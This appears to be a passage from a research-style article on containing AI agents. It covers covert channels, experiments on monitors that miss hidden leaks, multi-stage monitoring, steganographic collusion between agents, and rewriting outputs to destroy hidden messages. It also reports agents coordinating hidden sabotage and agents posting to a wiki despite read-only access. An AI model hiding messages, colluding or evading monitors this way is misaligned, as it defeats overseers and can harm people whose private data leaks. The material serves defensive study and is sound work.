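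Neither measure affects what the message says. If an agent can choose among eight equally good summaries of a document, its choice can carry three bits. Zhao and colleagues suggest fixed templates for sensitive work but admit that "covert channels cannot be completely eliminated". They aim to make the channels slow enough to be of little practical use, but don't say how slow that is. Their paper describes a concept without measurements, so nobody can yet say how much would leak or how much work the restrictions would prevent.

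Ordinary software wouldn't run in such a system without changes. Zhao and colleagues propose moving suitable tasks to it gradually and having a person approve risky steps, such as sending emails or transferring money.

### Keyword and perplexity filters

Many agents have to write free text, which doesn't fit a template. The simplest filters search that text for patterns, such as phrases from a confidential file. These filters take little compute and are good at catching accidental leaks, but they miss information in a form that nobody anticipated. For example, KAIROS misses a secret when an agent rewrites it.

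Another type of filter looks for text that seems unusual. A language model assigns each possible next character or token a probability p, and the surprisal of the one that appears is −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. If the average is three bits, the perplexity is 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, the same as if each character or token had been one of eight equally likely options.

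A key of characters chosen at random from a set of 64 has a surprisal of six bits per character, or a perplexity of 64. A good model predicts ordinary English at roughly one bit per character, or a perplexity of about 2. A filter can therefore easily spot a raw key in ordinary English text, but it will also flag serial numbers, rare names and other harmless text that is hard to predict.

A message with no listed pattern or strange text passes both filters, but it may still give away a secret. For example, "The patient has diabetes" is predictable English, but it discloses a diagnosis. A message can also hide information through steganography.

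### A test of monitors that read agents' messages

In October 2026, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues measured how well monitors detect that kind of leak in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*. In their scenario, an assistant on a user's device can read private records and delegates routine work to an agent in the cloud. A monitor reads every message between the two but can't see the private record behind it.

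The researchers created 64 fictional incident reports. The sender, a small model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read one report at a time and wrote a short message so that the receiver could route the incident to one of 16 destinations. Each report also contained administrative details that the receiver didn't need. The researchers compared messages from an honest sender with messages from a version set up to secretly convey one bit of those details.

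The receiver recovered the secret bit from all 8,192 test messages. It also sent 98.6% of the incidents to the right place, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender, so someone who checked only the quality of the work would have seen almost no difference.

The table gives each monitor's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen leaking message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

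| What the monitor used | Messages per decision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and structure of the text | 1 | 0.504 |
| Patterns of characters | 1 | 0.490 |
| Surprisal | 1 | 0.496 |
| Full knowledge of the leaking method | 1 | 0.645 |
| Full knowledge of the leaking method | 16 | 0.972 |

The surprisal filter flagged 14.3% of the leaking messages and 14.1% of the honest ones. Knowing the method helped monitors a great deal, but only after they had seen many messages. With an alarm threshold set for groups of 16 messages, the best monitor flagged 36 of 64 leaking groups and 1 of 64 honest groups.

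A second leaking sender imitated the honest one more closely. The receiver still recovered the bit 97.7% of the time, and the best monitor's AUC for groups of 16 fell to 0.540. Only a monitor given the true secret bit behind each message could detect this sender reliably.

Pandey and colleagues also proved that a monitor that sees only the messages still has this weakness no matter how many it reads. A leak is a link between messages and private records, and the messages can have exactly the same overall statistics whether or not that link exists, so the monitor can't rule it out. Giving the monitor the private records would help, unless the sender and receiver share a secret key.

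The experiment used one small model and one artificial task. It also covered only the case where somebody had tampered with the software around the model, so it doesn't show how often a model would do this on its own. The honest sender was instructed not to mention the administrative details, but 18.8% of its messages did.

Restricting the messages worked much better than inspecting them. The researchers replaced each message with the name of its destination, or with "reject" if it had no valid destination. The receiver made the same decisions as before, but its accuracy in recovering the secret bit fell from 100% to 49.95%, no better than guessing.

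After this change, a sender can leak information only by sending incidents to the wrong place. At the observed error rate of 1.4%, each message can carry at most 0.163 bits of private information beyond what the correct destination reveals. Leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 1,570 messages, and leaking it faster would require more errors, which people might notice. This protection works only when the receiver doesn't need free text. Otherwise an operator may have to look for hidden messages or rewrite the text to destroy them.

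### One leak in a million outputs

When leaks are very rare, even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day, one of which is a leak, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. If it has a 90% chance of catching the leak, only about one alarm in 11,000 will be real.

If a monitor flagged 10,000 harmless outputs a day, checking each one for five minutes would take 833 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would see so many false alarms that they might dismiss a real one. If the monitor instead blocked every flagged output without a human check, those 10,000 harmless outputs would never be released.

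The usual answer is to have a second, more careful monitor check whatever the first one flags, and perhaps a third after that. The table assumes that each stage wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs and catches 90% of the leaks it receives, and that it makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Stages | Outputs the last stage checks each day | False alarms each day | Chance of catching the leak | Share of alarms that are real |
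|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 81% | 1 in 124 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 73% | 42% |

The later monitors can be expensive because they read so few outputs. A second monitor that costs 100 times as much per output as the first adds only as much to the total cost as the first does. But each added monitor gives a leak another chance to get out, because an output is released if any one monitor clears it. In practice, the monitors' errors also won't be independent. If one language model flags a harmless output because it is unusual, the next may well flag it too, so there would probably be more false alarms than the table shows.

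### OpenAI's detectors and reviewers

OpenAI has used a system of this kind in its research since August 2026. Previously, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every training run that used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools.

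The first stage consists of small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token. They need to use little compute because a million outputs of 500 tokens each contain 500 million tokens to check. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flagged one token in 10,000 would raise 50,000 false flags.

Suspicious cases go to increasingly powerful automated reviewers, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole session. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response.

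These monitors can use more information than the ones Pandey and colleagues tested, because they have access to the model's internals and to what it did before it wrote a message. Replaying an answer shows only that the server ran the model faithfully.

Other companies have built similar systems. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reported in January 2026 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were both using internal detectors that need little compute and pass difficult cases to a language model. Those systems are meant to detect people misusing a model rather than a model misbehaving. Google DeepMind noted that known tricks for getting around safeguards worked more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

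OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company didn't say what share of its total computing it monitors. If that share were a quarter, monitoring would add 5% to the total. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers.

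### Blocking an output or raising an alarm afterwards

KAIROS stops an action before it takes effect, whereas OpenAI's research monitors mostly flag actions the model has already taken. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a model can continue for an hour after detection.

If uploads are limited, an hour's delay before an alert matters little for model weights. With a limit of 1 terabyte a day, at most 42 gigabytes can leave in an hour, or about 4% of a one-terabyte model. But an hour is far too long if the output is a password or a command that deletes somebody's records. The July break-in at Hugging Face was harmful because of what the agents did there, and an alert could not have undone that.

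Some monitors fall between the two. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that can pause a long session and ask the user to review it, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI had withdrawn an internal model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, and added this monitor before restoring limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. Because OpenAI already knew about these incidents, the replay is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle new kinds of misbehaviour.

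One advantage of alarms over blocking is that the monitor can wait for more evidence. The best monitor in Pandey and colleagues' test performed poorly on single messages but well on groups of 16. If it had been deciding which messages to release, it would have had to release 15 before it could judge the group. KAIROS gets some of the same benefit by postponing decisions, but only until the agent needs a real reply.

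It therefore makes sense to use both, blocking outputs that are clearly dangerous and raising an alarm when weaker signs add up. An operator also has to decide what happens when the monitor breaks. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central system for halting jobs is designed so that model output also stops if the system goes down. That is safer than September's failed shutdown, but a fault in the system can now interrupt harmless research.

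## Colluding agents and harm from very short messages

Upload limits, fixed formats and monitors reduce how much an untrusted model can tell somebody outside its sandbox. Schroeder de Witt argues that this may hardly reduce the harm when the outsider is another capable agent working with the model. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues had already described agents that coordinate through hidden messages, and they doubted that anyone could close every such channel. In a June 2026 note, Schroeder de Witt connects that worry to Lampson's confinement problem and asks how much a limit on leakage helps if some leakage always remains.

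Agents can already work together towards a hidden goal if someone gives them one. *The Best-Laid SCHEMEs* describes 17 programming tasks in which several copies of a model can carry out hidden sabotage only if all of them cooperate. Tests with GPT 5.1 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed that such sabotage is practical.

### Why a limit on leakage may not limit harm

Schroeder de Witt starts with a customer who can't use Lampson's remedy of calculating the bill herself. The billing program is old, proprietary and too complicated to rewrite or share, so she can only check that each bill looks roughly right. The program's owner can still learn no more than the number of bits each bill can carry multiplied by the number of bills. If each bill can only be one of two amounts and she gets one a month, the owner learns at most 12 bits about her in a year.

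That limit holds however clever the billing program is, but it doesn't determine which 12 bits the owner learns. A program that leaks by accident will probably leak something useless, such as a fragment of a file. A strategic sender can reason about what the receiver will do with a message, so it can pick the fact that harms the customer most. In a credit record, this might be whether she is likely to default on a loan.

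The receiver still has to know which fact the bill refers to. Schroeder de Witt relies on Schelling points, which are answers that people settle on without talking because each expects the other to choose them. If two strangers win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, most will say heads. Two agents that have learned from much of the same text share a lot of knowledge about what matters to lenders, so the sender doesn't have to use any of its 12 bits to explain which fact it chose. It sends only the value, which takes one bit for a yes or no.

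One objection is that this is just compression with a codebook the agents already had. Schroeder de Witt accepts that description but thinks the danger is that the agents choose what to keep according to the damage it can do.

An ordinary program can also leak a well-chosen fact. The owner of Lampson's service might want the customer's data, and a dishonest programmer could have written the service to reveal exactly one damaging fact. Security researchers also had measures that weigh a leak by its value to an attacker long before 2026, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges. Learned agents are more flexible. The programmer had to decide in advance what to leak, but two capable agents might settle on a fact after one of them has read the record, even if nobody planned a leak.

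### One fact from a medical record

Suppose a hospital's agent reads a patient's 200-page record, with about 3,000 characters per page. At eight bits per character, the record contains about 4.8 million bits. The agent then sends a bill to an insurer's agent, and the hospital allows only two possible amounts. The bill can carry at most one bit, or about 0.00002% of the record.

That bit could reveal whether the record has an odd number of pages, which is no use to an insurer. The same bit could instead reveal whether the patient has an incurable illness, and the insurer could then refuse to cover her. If several illnesses would worry an insurer, its agent might not know which one the bill refers to, but the sender can avoid this problem by answering a broader question, such as whether the patient will be expensive to insure.

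Reporting whether a patient has a rare illness takes even less capacity. If 1% of patients have it, each answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always no. For 1,000 patients, about 81 bits are enough on average to tell the insurer who has the illness, which is less than a third of the length of a single 256-bit key.

### When a small leak does mean little harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which is enough for a limit on leakage to limit harm as well:

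- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge or history to recognise the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most damaging fact.

It is hard to show that a learned model isn't strategic, because nobody has a complete specification of its behaviour to check it against. An operator who treats a model as untrusted has already decided not to assume that it isn't strategic. A channel's capacity is easier to check, at least if the operator knows about the channel, because that only requires counting how many bits it can carry.

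Theft of model weights normally meets the capacity condition, because the harm comes from having a working copy. RAND advised developers to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the file, but a tenth of a one-terabyte file is still 800 billion bits. Leaking a yes-or-no fact about the weights would not do comparable damage. A sender can compress the file or send the most useful parts first, but it can't fit a working model into a few hundred bits. An upload limit therefore still protects the weights when the sender is trying to defeat it.

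The exception is a short secret that gives access to the long one, such as a key to a less protected copy of the weights.

The capacity condition is much stricter for private facts about people. The hospital would have to let out fewer than 81 bits about all 1,000 patients combined. Even that wouldn't protect every patient, because identifying one among 1,000 takes only ten bits. With a limit of 50 bits, the agent could expose five of the ten patients who have the illness. To protect everyone, the hospital would have to reduce the capacity to almost nothing, which Schroeder de Witt regards as removing the channel rather than narrowing it.

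For some narrow tasks, it is possible to prove a limit on what a message reveals. Pandey and colleagues did this by reducing each message to the name of one of 16 destinations. At the error rate they observed, a receiver trying to learn a fact that was equally likely to be true or false could guess correctly from one message at most 51.4% of the time, even if it shared a secret key with the sender.

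### What the theory of undetectable messages proves

If the hospital can't close the channel, it may also be unable to detect when the agents use it. The theory of steganography describes when detection is impossible. In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons imagined two prisoners planning an escape in letters that the warden reads. Their hidden messages are perfectly secure if the letters containing them follow exactly the same probabilities as ordinary letters, because then even a warden with unlimited computing power can't tell the two apart. In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn defined a weaker standard, under which the letters may differ but no warden can find the differences with a feasible amount of computation. Most modern encryption relies on a similar standard.

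*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) proves that a model's responses can carry a hidden payload without the text getting any worse, and that nobody without the secret key can distinguish them from ordinary responses.

These proofs assume that the text has enough entropy, meaning it is unpredictable enough to carry a message. The answer to "What is two plus two?" has almost no entropy. English has roughly one bit of entropy per character, so a 500-word answer could carry at most about 3,000 bits, enough in theory for eleven 256-bit keys.

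The proofs also depend on what the two sides share. The version of perfect security that Schroeder de Witt helped develop requires a secret random key and a receiver that can at least partly predict the sender's output. Other methods need only public keys that both sides can look up. A 2026 method by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir lets two agents agree on a key in the open if their messages have enough entropy, but an impostor could forge messages.

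Most of these results concern a passive warden, who reads the letters without changing them. Hopper and his co-authors also found that hidden messages can survive some tampering, but Schroeder de Witt concludes that no existing method has a principled guarantee against a warden who deliberately alters letters to destroy hidden messages.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reports early signs that models can hide simple messages in ordinary text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning is harder for them to learn.

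### Keeping agents from sharing context

An operator could try to meet the condition about shared knowledge by keeping the agents apart. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how much two agents can do without prior agreement. One agent knew which of four network connections was malicious and had instructions to keep this confidential while summarising a public report. The other worked for a different company and had to choose which connection to block. A monitor read every summary, and after each round both agents learned whether the choice was right. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents chose the malicious connection 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

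Their success depended on memory. A receiver with no history was right 26.2% of the time when given the same messages, so wiping the receiver's memory after each exchange would have protected the secret. Shortening the memory would not have been enough, because a receiver that remembered only the last eight rounds was still right 95.6% of the time. A complete reset would set back a long project, because the agent would also forget its work.

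A reset doesn't remove what models learned in training either. In another experiment, new Sol agents had to match weather descriptions to numbers, and they favoured the same order before exchanging any messages. Their shared expectations helped less with compass directions. An operator could use models from different developers to reduce this overlap, but in a simpler version of the task, Sol understood Claude Sonnet 5's choices well above chance, though Sonnet did no better than guessing when interpreting Sol's.

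The experiment did not test the boldest step of Schroeder de Witt's argument. The researchers chose the secret and scored both agents on whether the receiver acted on it, so the agents never had to find the most damaging fact in a long record. The agents' ability to pass on the secret also varied between models, and when GPT-5.6 Luna was the sender, the receiver did no better than chance.

Outside the laboratory, operators have to find every place where agents can leave notes. OpenAI's agents used a package service for this, and Import AI (2026) reports about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, apparently by OpenAI agents that were supposed to have read-only access to the web.

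### More capable monitors

Schroeder de Witt argues that progress in AI helps agents more than it helps the monitors watching them. Agents can disguise their messages to counter a monitor that reads more accurately. If an overseer poses as a fellow conspirator to see whether an agent responds, agents that authenticate their messages can recognise the impostor. Better engineering can narrow a channel further, but the agents will use whatever capacity is left to send the fact that matters most.

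The theory supports him for a monitor that only reads messages, because if no feasible computation can find a hidden message, a more capable monitor won't find it either.

His answer is less convincing when the monitor can see more than the messages. In one experiment, Dineen and colleagues compared the agents' final messages with the true secrets and worked out a rule for decoding them. The rule recovered the secret from fourth-round messages more often than the receiver had at the time. A company that holds the private records could also look for such patterns, unless the agents share a secret key.

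Anwar and colleagues, who include Schroeder de Witt, propose watching what the receiver does with a message. They compare it with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The difference is the steganographic gap:

gap = receiver's gain from the message − sentinel's gain from the message

Suppose a message raises the receiver's success rate at a task from 50% to 80%, but the sentinel's only from 50% to 60%. The gap between their gains is 20 percentage points, which suggests that the receiver got something from the message that the sentinel couldn't. In principle, this comparison can detect a hidden message even if the text is perfectly disguised, because the agents have no reason to send one that never affects what the receiver does.

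In his note, Schroeder de Witt says that this approach helps only if the change in behaviour becomes visible in time to prevent harm. That can be difficult, as the insurer example shows. Suppose the insurer normally refuses 5% of applicants, has no legitimate way to learn about the illness, and refuses all ten patients who have it. The chance of this happening by coincidence is 0.05<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 10 trillion, so an auditor who saw every decision could be almost certain of a leak. But by then ten patients would have been refused cover. After the first refusal, the auditor would have seen only an event with a one-in-20 chance of happening anyway, which is too little evidence to accuse anybody. The insurer also might not show the hospital its decisions at all.

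Watching behaviour can therefore expose repeated collusion, and perhaps deter it, but it comes too late to prevent the harm from a single leak. Schroeder de Witt suggests designing systems to limit the harm a leaked fact can do, partly by changing incentives. If the law required insurers to accept every applicant on equal terms, for example, the hospital's one bit would be worth much less to them.

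### Rewriting every output

An active warden changes every message enough to destroy anything hidden in it while keeping what the receiver needs, instead of trying to detect hidden messages. Hopper and his co-authors mention postal censors who deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random.

Fisk and colleagues (2002), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built this idea into a firewall. They introduced the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for a level of accuracy that is good enough for users but too low for hidden messages to survive. They focused on network protocols, where each field has an exact meaning and engineers can work out what is safe to change.

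Cryptographers found good theoretical reasons to put an intermediary between communicating parties. In 2009 Alwen, Katz and colleagues explained that when parties communicate directly, a protocol with any reasonable degree of privacy can't rule out hidden messages between them. This result assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse and underlie most cryptography. Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, had already proposed sending all traffic through an honest mediator that filters and re-randomises it. However, these results apply to protocols whose messages are precisely specified, so they don't cover English prose, which has no such specification.

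Tampering is especially effective against agents that don't yet share a secret key. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, proved that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. A longer text therefore makes the message more fragile, since agents who spread it over 100 times as much text force the warden to make only about ten times as many changes.

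In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested rewriting on text from language models. They hid messages of one to four bits in the word choices of 104 responses, then had a small model rewrite the responses.

| When the system rewrites a response | Hidden messages stopped | Ordinary responses altered |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags it | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
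| When a detector set for about 1% false alarms flags it | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriter was the same each time, so the difference in results came from the detector. An operator who rewrites only suspicious messages is still relying on detection. Dimgba and Williams counted a message as stopped if the receiver couldn't recover all of it, so part of a stopped message may sometimes have got through, which matters when one bit is enough to do harm.

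Even if every message is rewritten, agents can still communicate covertly, because the rewriter has to preserve the meaning and agents can hide messages in it. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that messages encoded in the pattern of a model's reasoning survived paraphrasing better than messages encoded in keywords. Paraphrasing with knowledge of the strategy blocked much of this hidden communication.

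Dineen and colleagues also rewrote the final messages of pairs that had already learned to communicate, which cut the receiver's accuracy from 98.8% to 45%. If the receiver's wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other three connections, the information in each message fell from about 1.9 bits to about 0.14. Seven or eight rewritten messages about the same secret could still add up to one bit. Three other pairs learned to communicate even though their messages were rewritten from the first round, reaching final accuracies of 75% to 87.5%. This suggests that agents can adapt to a warden that is there from the start, though three pairs is a very small sample.

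### Code and data that must arrive unchanged

Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. In one of Dineen and colleagues' examples, the rewrite changed logs that were available into logs under active review. Such a mistake may be tolerable in a summary, but a single wrong digit can ruin a program, an encryption key or a table of laboratory results.

One advantage of exact data for the warden is that the sender has no choices in which to hide a message when the task fully determines the correct output. For example, a hospital can compare a copied laboratory result with the original and reject the copy if they differ.

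Hidden messages are harder to remove from code because the code must still work afterwards, and many different programs can do the same job. An automatic formatter can standardise a program's layout without changing what it does, but the sender's choice of method remains. Tailor (2026) proves in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* that a free choice among valid alternatives can carry a hidden message. If a program has 20 places where the sender can choose between two equally good methods, those choices can carry 20 bits. A warden that standardises 19 of them leaves one bit, which may be all the sender needs.

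The warden could instead ask a trusted model to write the program again from its specification. This would remove most of the untrusted model's choices, but if the trusted model can do the job, the operator hardly needs the untrusted one. If the trusted model is weaker, its version may contain new bugs, and somebody has to test the program again.

Tailor proposes a public rule that picks one of the valid alternatives, and a checker that rejects any message that breaks it. In the strictest version, which required a cryptographic proof for every message, a typical message took 27.5 seconds, so 50 messages in sequence would take about 23 minutes. Somebody also has to define the valid alternatives beforehand, which is practical for a choice among a few tools but not for most programs.
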